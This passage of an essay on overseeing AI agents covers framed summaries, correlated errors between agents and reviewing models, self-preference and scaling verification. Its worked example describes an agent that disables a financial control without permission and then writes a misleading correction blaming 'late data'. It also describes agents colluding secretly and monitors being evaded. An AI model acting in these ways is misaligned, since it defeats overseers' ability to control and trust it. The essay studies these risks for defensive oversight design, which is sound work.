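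People can keep some of the judgement for themselves by deciding in advance what always counts as serious. SANS recommends planting fake passwords and servers, which no legitimate job needs, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. Suppose agents try a fake password in one harmless run in 100,000 and in 30 per cent of serious runs. In the original example, there would be 30 true alerts and 10 false ones, so three in four would be real. Nobody would have to ask a model how important the alerts were.

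The other 70 serious runs would not set anything off. An agent that adds a digit to order numbers has no use for a stolen password, so the manager would still depend on her assistant to notice the renumbering and think it worth mentioning.

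## How do AI summaries change what their readers conclude?

When an assistant does mention an event, the manager usually reads a few sentences about it instead of the log. Those sentences can lead her to the wrong decision even if they are all true.

Suppose an agent has to send out a sales report by 08:00, and its log contains these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:40 | The duplicate check rejects a file of Finnish orders. |
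| 07:43 | The agent asks the on-call manager for permission to switch off the check. Nobody answers. |
| 07:46 | The Finnish shops send a corrected file. The agent doesn't open it. |
| 07:51 | The agent switches off the check and loads the first file. |
| 07:58 | It sends the report, with total sales 0.4 per cent too high. |
| 08:20 | It switches the check back on and sends a corrected report, with a note that blames "late data". |

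An assistant could summarise the incident like this:

> *Resolved service problem.* An import failure put this morning's sales report at risk. The agent could not reach the on-call manager, so it used a workaround and met the 08:00 deadline. It then found a 0.4 per cent error and sent a corrected report.

Or like this:

> *Control breach.* An agent disabled a financial control without permission and sent a report that overstated sales. It later issued a correction, in which it blamed late data and did not mention the control.

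The manager would probably close the case after reading the first summary, but after reading the second, she might restrict the agent's access and have somebody recheck last month's reports.

The two summaries differ in emphasis and in what they omit, but neither contains a false statement. If the first had claimed that the on-call manager approved the workaround, she could have disproved it by opening the log. "Used a workaround" and "disabled a financial control" describe the same command, and "a 0.4 per cent error" and "overstated sales" describe the same mistake. The first summary leaves out the misleading note, and the second leaves out the unanswered request for permission.

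The label at the start of a summary may matter most. If a company investigates every control breach but no resolved service problems, the assistant's choice of label determines whether an incident is investigated. An assistant that adopts the agent's viewpoint, as some did in the Hugging Face investigation, would be more likely to label the incident a resolved service problem.

### Same facts, different choice

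Wording can change decisions even when no information is left out. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
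|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people live | One-in-three chance that all 600 live, otherwise none do | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do | 22% |

The outcomes in the two rows are identical, but most people chose the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among doctors and university staff, so expertise doesn't seem to remove it. But the choices were hypothetical, and the effect may be smaller when people have time to work through the numbers.

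### How often do models shift the meaning?

A summary can shorten a claim by leaving out its limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models for this, using 4,900 of their summaries of scientific texts. A conclusion counted as broad if it applied to a whole group without giving a quantity, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

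A study found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them and did not mention the doses or the 26 weeks. An assistant summarizing agent logs could drop similar details, turning "agents switched off a check in three of last week's 40 late jobs" into "agents switch off checks when they are late".

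For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that their summaries would contain a broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek summarized them, 46 of its summaries contained one after a simple request, and 87 did after the instruction to avoid inaccuracies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24, and none of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts.

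Some of these changes are harmless, since even replacing "did not increase" with "does not increase" counted. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the finding about accuracy is a good reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

Summaries can also change the tone of the source text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had a model label source texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in 26 per cent of cases, averaged across the models they tested. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that most changes were to or from neutral. Changes from positive to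 negative and from negative to positive each occurred in at most about 2 per cent of summaries.

A changed label doesn't always mean a worse summary. In one example, a customer praised a tablet at length, listed its faults and ended by saying they were returning it. The labelling model rated the review as neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it as negative. Many people would think the summary was closer to the customer's final opinion.

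### What readers do with a slanted summary

The same researchers tested whether a shift in tone affects people's choices. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Of the summary readers, 84 per cent said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the originals. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 60 per cent, though the researchers describe it as 32 per cent more likely. They chose summaries with extreme changes of tone, so an ordinary summary would probably have much less effect.

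In a larger experiment, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (*First Impressions*, 2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants rated each product three times on a five-point scale, first after seeing its description and then after reading each of an AI summary and customer reviews. Half read the summary first, and half read the reviews first. The researchers had rewritten some of the summaries by hand to reverse their judgements, for example by describing a fast autofocus as slow.

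The summaries moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points toward the summary's view when they came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they came after. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, even in conditions where the summary had influenced them more. A manager may likewise think she formed her view from the log when she formed it from the summary she read first.

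Shoppers rating a dog lead have little at stake. The closest evidence from professionals concerns doctors, and it is mixed. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* had reviewers compare summaries by models and physicians without knowing which was which. One reviewer noted that a physician's summary mentioned chest pain as well as abdominal pain, which changed the list of possible diagnoses. So one added detail can redirect a doctor's thinking, but the reviewers weren't treating the patients.

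*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, tested whether software could distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The software did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors were therefore probably not just copying the chatbot, but the comparison could have missed changes that affected only a few patients, or that pushed different patients' care in different directions.

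By contrast, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a model's help made physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. The study covered 736 pairs of decisions by 46 physicians and tested a model's answers to questions about skin conditions, and summaries may work differently. There seems to be no published experiment in which managers or officials make decisions from AI summaries of what agents did.

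### Why omissions are harder to notice than falsehoods

Both summaries of the Finnish incident leave out the corrected file that arrived at 07:46, which the agent could have loaded with the check still on. The manager should probably tell her agents to look for a new file before they ask to switch anything off, but neither summary gives her a reason to think of this.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave the reader no claim to check. If the summary includes a false statement that somebody approved the command, she can look for the approval. She can find an omission only if she already knows the missing fact, if something else in the summary seems odd without it, or if she reads the log, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing. Checking five statements might take her ten minutes, but checking that a summary of one of the longest Hugging Face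 transcripts leaves out nothing important could take weeks.

Doctors who use AI summaries notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' records, most of them positive. When physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. The true gap may be larger, since they could report only the omissions they noticed. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", an invented fact that a doctor could correct by checking one line of the record.

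Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, found a different pattern in 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common failure was a claim that the trial data didn't support. Which failure is most common probably depends on the task and on how hard someone looks for gaps.

### Three possible remedies

**A second summary from another viewpoint.** The manager could have one assistant defend the agent and another accuse it. By reading both summaries above, she would have learned about the unanswered request and the misleading note, but not about the corrected file.

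No published study seems to have tested whether reading a pair of AI summaries leads to better decisions. In the shopping experiment, the first source people read anchored their judgement, and only the customer reviews could change it afterwards. This suggests that a second AI summary may do less to change the manager's mind than the log itself would. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help much, since Peters and Chin-Yee repeated their tests and found no significant change in how often models broadened conclusions.

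Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gives more encouraging evidence for presenting a problem differently. People made two choices between gambles, and 73 per cent picked a combination that was worse, whatever happened, than one that only 3 per cent picked. When the researchers combined the sums and presented each combination as a single option, all 86 people in a new group chose the better one. But those people could see which was better by simple arithmetic, and two opposing accounts of an incident seldom make the right decision so obvious.

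**Software can list facts that a summary may have left out.** The best evidence comes from *OmitEHR* (2026), a tool that ranks facts likely to be missing from an AI summary of a hospital stay. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten as omissions, and both confirmed 2.84. A rival method that used GPT-5-mini as a judge scored 3.32 and 0.68.

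In 24 of the 25 cases, the short list included at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. But the clinicians agreed on only about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed, so what counts as a real omission depends a lot on the reader. The study also did not test whether doctors with the list would treat patients differently. A list for agent logs would have to be very selective, because a summary leaves out nearly everything in a long transcript. The list could therefore omit the corrected file too.

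**A fixed checklist.** The company could require every incident summary to answer the same questions:

- Which safeguards did the agent change?
- Who gave permission?
- What did the agent tell other people about it?
- What else could it have done?

An assistant with nothing to report under a heading would have to write "none" or leave a visible gap. Readers would notice either more easily than a topic the summary never mentioned. If the assistant wrote "none" under the last question, the manager could check that against the log and might find the corrected file.

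*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* used summaries of this kind for patients who needed a new heart valve. People filled in a template that required them to confirm, deny or give a value for every listed characteristic. But models chose the treatment instead of doctors, so the study can't show whether checklists help human readers. There seems to be no direct evidence on that question.

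The categories on a checklist can also affect the answers. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) gave models identical descriptions of patients and asked them to choose a level of opioid treatment. Adding a "medium" option changed many of their choices, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, if the company's form allowed only "minor" and "serious" incidents, adding "moderate" could change how many serious incidents the manager hears about, even if the agents behaved the same way.

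### Human subordinates frame and omit too

Managers have always depended on subordinates who soften bad news and leave out their own mistakes, and nobody can write a neutral summary of a complicated event. Some comparisons find that models summarise about as well as people. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found this for summaries of medical advice on knee injuries, but it didn't test what people would decide after reading them. In the emergency department comparison, reviewers criticised the physicians' summaries for omissions too. One reviewer preferred the model's summary because the physician had left out a patient's history of heart rhythm problems, which might have explained a fall.

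*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found that specialists preferred summaries written by people to those written by AI models, even when they couldn't reliably tell which was which. The specialists listed missing key concepts among the models' main weaknesses.

Even if a model's summaries are as good as a person's, having one model write all of them can make it more likely that they all leave out the same fact. Suppose each of three subordinates has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out an important fact. If they work independently, all three will leave it out only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), so a manager who hears from all of them will nearly always learn about it. Three copies of one model, each with the same 30 per cent chance, could all leave it out close to 30 per cent of the time if they tend to omit the same things.

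AI summaries do seem to be skewed in consistent ways. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that models were poor at capturing patients' personal, emotional and value-based information. *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. If an assistant's summaries of agents' work were similarly too positive, the worst incidents would look milder in every manager's report, so comparing reports would not reveal the problem.

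Other people can also exploit a bias that appears in every reader's summaries. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews, because fake reviews resemble each other and the summaries emphasise recurring themes. Their evidence is indirect and comes from comparing products that are more and less likely to attract fake reviews. Agents also copy phrases from one another. If several hundred of them repeat that a command was "approved", an assistant might give that claim more weight than the one log entry showing that nobody answered the request for approval.

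A shared habit is easier to measure and correct than the separate habits of a thousand subordinates. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76 per cent when they set models to produce the least random wording. A company could make that kind of change for all its managers in an afternoon. The model's developer could change everyone's summaries just as quickly by releasing a new version, and a manager who then saw fewer control breaches in her summaries might conclude that her agents had improved.

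## Do assistants miss the same things as the agents they explain?

An assistant may not recognise a mistake in a transcript if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose the Danish shops send a late file of orders dated 04/05/2026. The agent reads this as 5 April, as an American would, and adds the orders to April's sales, but the Danes meant 4 May. When the manager asks her assistant to check the import, the assistant also reads the date as 5 April and reports that the orders are in the right month.

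An agent and an assistant might share a mistake like this for several reasons. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and refine them by similar methods, such as rewarding the answers that people prefer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests both as reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made strongly correlated errors on 568 forecasting questions, but doesn't test them. The agent and the assistant may also run on the same model, as some did in the OpenAI investigation. The assistant also usually reads the agent's reasons before it judges what the agent did, so if the transcript calls the file "the April orders", the assistant starts with that idea. An assistant might also misreport on purpose, in which case agreement from another copy of the same model would be even weaker evidence.

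### What shared errors cost

Suppose the agent gets 10 per cent of its jobs wrong, and the assistant misjudges 10 per cent of the jobs it reviews. If their errors are independent, both err on 1 per cent of jobs. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, and each errs at the rate *e*, the share of jobs on which both err is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The overlap can't exceed *e*, so it can be at most *e* − *e*², or *e*(1 − *e*), above chance. The correlation determines how much of that possible excess occurs.

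| Correlation | Both err | Agent's mistakes that the assistant misses | Unnoticed mistakes in 4,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 112 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 220 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 400 |

The assistant is correct on 90 per cent of jobs in every row. A company that tested it on a random selection of jobs would therefore get the same score whichever row applied, even if the assistant missed more than half of the agent's mistakes.

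Better models help less when errors are correlated. If the agent and the assistant both halve their error rates to 5 per cent and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on 0.25 per cent of jobs, a quarter of the earlier figure. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both be wrong on 2.6 per cent, about half the earlier figure, and the assistant would still miss just over half of the agent's mistakes.

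Adding reviewers has limits too. In statistical terms, *n* reviewers with an average correlation of *ρ* provide about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasters running on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers would be worth no more than two.

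### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

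Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. Wrong answers counted as right whenever they matched the marking model's own mistakes, so weaker models scored too high, especially those from the same company. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, since two accurate models often agree just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

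CAPA = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*).

Here *A* is how often the models agree, and *C* is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Two unrelated models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3, or about 65 per cent, of the questions. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80 per cent, their CAPA is about 0.42.

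Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). The researchers also compared the mistakes of 130 models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

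Jo, Garg and Raghavan object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that some questions are hard for everyone, so even unrelated models will fail on them together. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a blind spot that every model shares looks just like a hard question. They found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared once they added other companies' models. They conclude that such measurements depend heavily on the baseline the analyst chooses.

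The manager misses the error in the Danish file whether the assistant and the agent share a blind spot or the case is hard for every model. The reason matters more when she chooses a remedy, because another company's model might not have the same blind spot but would probably struggle with a case that is hard for every model.

Recent results suggest that using an assistant from a different company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Across the study's six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and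 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Allowing for the difficulty of the cases, as measured by weaker models' errors, made almost no difference on this test.

Even unanimous reviewers can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so the models may have had the better answer in some of the 51.

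These studies used short questions and responses, not long agent transcripts. Noticing a mistake in somebody else's work can also be easier than avoiding it, so the correlation between an agent's errors and its reviewer's may be lower than these studies found. There seems to be no good estimate of that correlation.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that models can recognise their own text and that better recognition goes with stronger self-preference.

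A model that accepts its own wrong answer may just be a poor judge of hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether the model accepts a similarly bad answer from a comparable model just as readily. *Verification Mirage* (2026) made this kind of comparison using questions about medical images. Each of six models accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though the researchers hid which model wrote each answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were also too ready to accept wrong solutions from models in their own family, and that they accepted wrong solutions more often when the solutions were more similar to their own.

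When models judge agents' work, they appear to favour their own family only slightly. In *INFUSE* (2026), three models judged 2,996 agent transcripts, and GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards agents from its own family. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured its family. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked five systems in the same order. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studied a system that maintains a company's documentation, found no consistent favouritism either. These results don't rule out shared blind spots, because comparing judges with each other can't reveal a mistake that they all accept.

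Models judge their own work much more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions, either in that conversation or in a fresh one. In one test, hidden instructions led a model to write insecure code, and the model was five times as likely to approve that code in the original conversation as in a fresh one. Giving one model more time to reason did not consistently help. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the leniency seems to come from the conversation itself.

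Khullar and colleagues did not test long agent runs, but the problem is easy to avoid. The manager should give the transcript to an assistant in a new conversation, rather than ask agent B at the end of its run whether it was right to switch off the duplicate check. The new assistant won't be committed to what B did, but if it runs on the same model, it will have the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge.

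### What would make a reviewer more independent?

**Using a model from another developer** changes the private training data and the details of the company's methods, but much of the public text stays the same. The other model may also be worse. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), models from three companies matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 99, 79 and 58 of 100 cases. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 could not find the errors in stronger models' mathematics.

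Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models. The average correlation was 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. On the 400 cases, a majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set, the mixed group did better, by 71.3 per cent to 68. So a company should test any combination on its own cases before relying on it.

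Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, uses a model to approve or block some of an agent's actions. According to the firm Backslash Security, this model sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't influence its decision. In an example from Anthropic that resembles the duplicate check, an agent tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with a setting that skipped that check. The reviewing model blocks such attempts.

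Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested how much the evidence matters. They had the same model look for harm in two ways. One reviewer read the agent's transcript, including its final message. The other saw no transcript and inspected the files and systems that the agent had left behind. For 127 harmful runs, the results were:

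| | Transcript reviewer caught it | Transcript reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **State reviewer caught it** | 66 | 33 |
| **State reviewer missed it** | 10 | 18 |

The transcript reviewer caught 60 per cent of the harms, the state reviewer 78 per cent, and the two together 86 per cent. These rates imply a correlation of about 0.26 between their misses, although both reviewers were the same model. The tests are too different to compare this directly with the correlation of 0.56 between GPT, Claude and Grok, but the results suggest that changing the evidence may help more than changing the model. On two of the three sets of tasks, the transcript reviewer missed 31 harms, and in 27 of those cases it mentioned that the action was authorised, requested or routine.

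The state reviewer had weaknesses too. It raised 14 false alarms on 86 harmless runs, compared with six for the transcript reviewer, and it can't explain why an agent acted. Giving one reviewer both kinds of evidence didn't solve the problem, because that reviewer inspected the systems less thoroughly. Setia and colleagues recommend two separate reviews, with an alert if either finds harm.

Other people's opinions can also make a reviewer less independent. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models full transcripts and tools to check the finished work, then added a note falsely claiming that an expert had already reached a verdict. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts a model had got right without it. In most of these cases, the two Claude models had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. The note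 had about half as much effect when it was placed in the middle of the transcript, where an agent's own comments would be.

In a related test, telling the model that the agent had made a particular error swayed it much more than asking it to check for one. So the manager should ask "which month do these orders belong to?" rather than "the agent says April, is that right?" She should also not show the second reviewer the first one's verdict.

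**Checks that don't use AI.** A program that compares a file before and after a run lists every changed line, whatever the agent wrote about the changes. Such a comparison would have helped Setia and colleagues' state reviewer, which in one case couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. For the Danish orders, the manager could compare the sales reports with the bank receipts, which would show that April's reported sales were too high and May's too low.

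Such checks don't depend on a model's training, but they can rely on the same data as the agent. If the company's accounts take their figures from the same orders table as the report, the two will agree on the wrong total. The bank's records avoid this problem because they come from outside the company. An assistant that writes the comparison may also build its own interpretation of the date into it. Checks written in advance can miss variations too. Setia and colleagues describe one that looks for a stolen file in a particular place and misses it if the agent saves it under another name.

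**People who know the subject.** A Danish bookkeeper would see at once that 04/05 means 4 May. By Kohli's measure, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and human annotators to 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison may favor the humans, since their majority defined the right answers. Colleagues with the same training may also share blind spots. The manager should show the bookkeeper the original file before the assistant's summary, because the summary's framing may shape her view.

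A company can estimate how much an assistant's errors overlap with its agents'. Suppose the bank receipts reveal 60 mistakes by agents. The assistant reviews those 60 transcripts, without the receipts, and misses 33 of the mistakes, or 55 per cent. If agents and assistant each err on 10 per cent of jobs overall, the correlation is

(0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

A second assistant that misses only 12 of the 60 would be a better reviewer, even if its overall error rate is the same. But the bank receipts show only the mistakes that change the totals, and either assistant may do better or worse on other mistakes.

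## How fast does the cost of checking answers grow?

Comparing the sales reports with the bank receipts takes little work because one comparison covers a month of orders. To check most other answers, somebody has to open the records. The manager therefore needs to know how much more human time and computing it will take to establish that an answer is right as her company adds agents. The increase depends on what the answer claims.

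To check the assistant's claim that agent B switched off the duplicate check, the user only has to open one log entry, no matter how many agents the company has. Claims about whole collections of records take more work to check, and some take far more.

### From "often" to "never"

Suppose the assistant reports that 30 per cent of agents' closing comments leave out the cause of the problem. The manager wants to check this figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true share is *p* and she reads *n* random comments, her margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, and in that case she needs

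*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385.

The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, so 385 comments are enough whether there are ten thousand runs or a billion. For the same reason, the investigators at OpenAI could test their coverage with only 100 messages.

Claims about rare behaviour take much more reading to check. Suppose the assistant claims that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 deletes a payment record. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no such run in a random sample of *n* would be 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 300,000. Reading that many runs at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, and the sample would support the claim only if none of the runs deleted a payment record. If one did, the manager would need a sample of about 474,000 runs, with no second deletion, to support the same claim.

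She may care about the number of incidents rather than the rate. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than ten of this month's 1,000,000 runs deleted a record, she has to read about 26 per cent of them, because a smaller sample could too easily miss all ten. If there were ten times as many runs, she would still have to read about 26 per cent, so she would have to read ten times as many.

The number of claims about interactions between agents grows even faster. A system of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2), and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

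| Claim | Cases to check | Hours at five minutes each | If the company doubles its agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B switched off the check | 1 | 0.1 | No change |
| About 30 per cent of comments omit the cause | 385 | 32 | No change |
| Fewer than 1 run in 100,000 deletes a record | 300,000 | 25,000 | No change |
| Fewer than ten of 1,000,000 runs deleted a record | 259,000 | 21,600 | Doubles |
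| No two of 1,200 agents worked together secretly | 719,400 | 60,000 | Quadruples |

The last row is a worst case, since most agents never deal with each other. If each one exchanges messages with ten others, there are only 6,000 pairs to check, and that number grows in proportion to the number of agents. But agents that work together secretly may not use the channels the company records. At OpenAI, they used a store of software packages instead.

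Five minutes per case may also be far too little. One of the long Hugging Face transcripts would take 150 hours to check, so even a sample of 385 cases of that length would take 29 working years. An assistant can pick out the relevant passages, but the manager is then relying on an assistant to check an assistant, and the two may miss the same things.

### Estimating what a sweep missed

Lawyers who hand over documents for a lawsuit often have to show that their search didn't miss too many relevant ones. One method is an elusion test. According to the law firm Sidley, the lawyers read a random sample of the null set, which is the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers rejected. A typical sample contains 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

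The manager can test a sweep in the same way. Suppose the sweep covers 1,000,000 records and flags 2,000. Her staff confirm that 1,600 of the flagged records are real cases. They then read 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged records and find three more cases.

- Estimated missed cases: 3 ÷ 3,000 × 998,000 = 998
- Estimated recall: 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 998) ≈ 62 per cent

An estimate based on three cases is imprecise, because another sample of the same size might easily have contained one or six. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 206 to 2,917 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from 35 to 89 per cent. Reading 30,000 records and finding 30 cases would narrow the range for recall to between 53 and 70 per cent, but it would take 2,500 hours instead of 250. Even if her staff had found nothing in the 3,000 records, the manager couldn't have ruled out nearly 1,000 missed cases.

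Real tests have the same weakness. In the lawsuit Deal Genius v. O2COOL, one side's null set held 590,706 documents. According to the ruling on FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 contained two documents that side should have handed over. That suggests it missed about 490 in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800.

This uncertainty matters more when real cases are rare. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes a test that also found three relevant documents, in a sample of 1,078 from a discard pile of about 100,000. It puts recall between 83 and 99 per cent, and the figures imply that reviewers had already found around 4,000 relevant documents. The manager is looking for fewer cases in a pile ten times as large.

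The estimate also assumes that her staff judged every record correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overstate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. If a quarter of the 1,600 confirmed cases were mistakes, recall would be 55 per cent rather than 62 per cent. If staff had instead overlooked three more cases in their sample of 3,000, recall would be 44 per cent.

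### Summaries of summaries

Layered summaries keep the manager's reading short. If each one covers ten items from the level below, six levels cover a million records, and ten times as many records need only one more level. But each level can drop something, as in the system of 1,111 agents. If each keeps a vital fact with probability 0.95, the fact reaches the top with probability

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

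With a seventh level, the chance of the fact reaching the top falls to 0.70. For the fact to reach the top of six levels 95 per cent of the time, each level would have to keep it more than 99.1 per cent of the time. Showing that a level is this reliable takes a sample of about 350 facts with none lost, compared with about 60 to show that it keeps 95 per cent.

Testing all the levels at once takes less work. Somebody picks 385 important facts from the original records and counts how many appear in the top summary, which gives the overall loss to within 5 percentage points for any number of levels. This test also doesn't assume that the levels lose facts independently. They may not, because the same model may write every level and drop the same kind of fact each time. Most of the work is in finding the 385 facts, since somebody has to read enough of the original records to recognise which facts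 are important.

### Having a second model look for the mistake

A person can also check an answer without reading a sample if another model, called a critic, finds the mistake for her. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had ten minutes per case to decide whether court files met each legal requirement in cases where the defendant had not responded. One group had an AI that flagged possible problems. A critic like this may save time on every case, but the total time would still grow in proportion to the number of cases. If the critic saved a quarter of the time per case and the number of cases doubled, the total would still rise by half.

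Critics can also be wrong, so somebody has to judge their objections. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposes a way to limit how much the judge has to check. Two models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One defends the answer, and the other attacks the part it identifies as weakest. They then argue only about that part, narrowing the dispute until it is simple enough for the judge to settle.

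*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large pull request, a proposed change to a program that other people review before it is added. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge looks up the version number and can settle the dispute without reading the rest of the code.

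In theory, the saving is enormous. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which one side writes down the result of every step in a calculation and the other points to one step as wrong. The judge reads which step it is and checks it against its two inputs. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge has to read at most

log₂ *s* + 3

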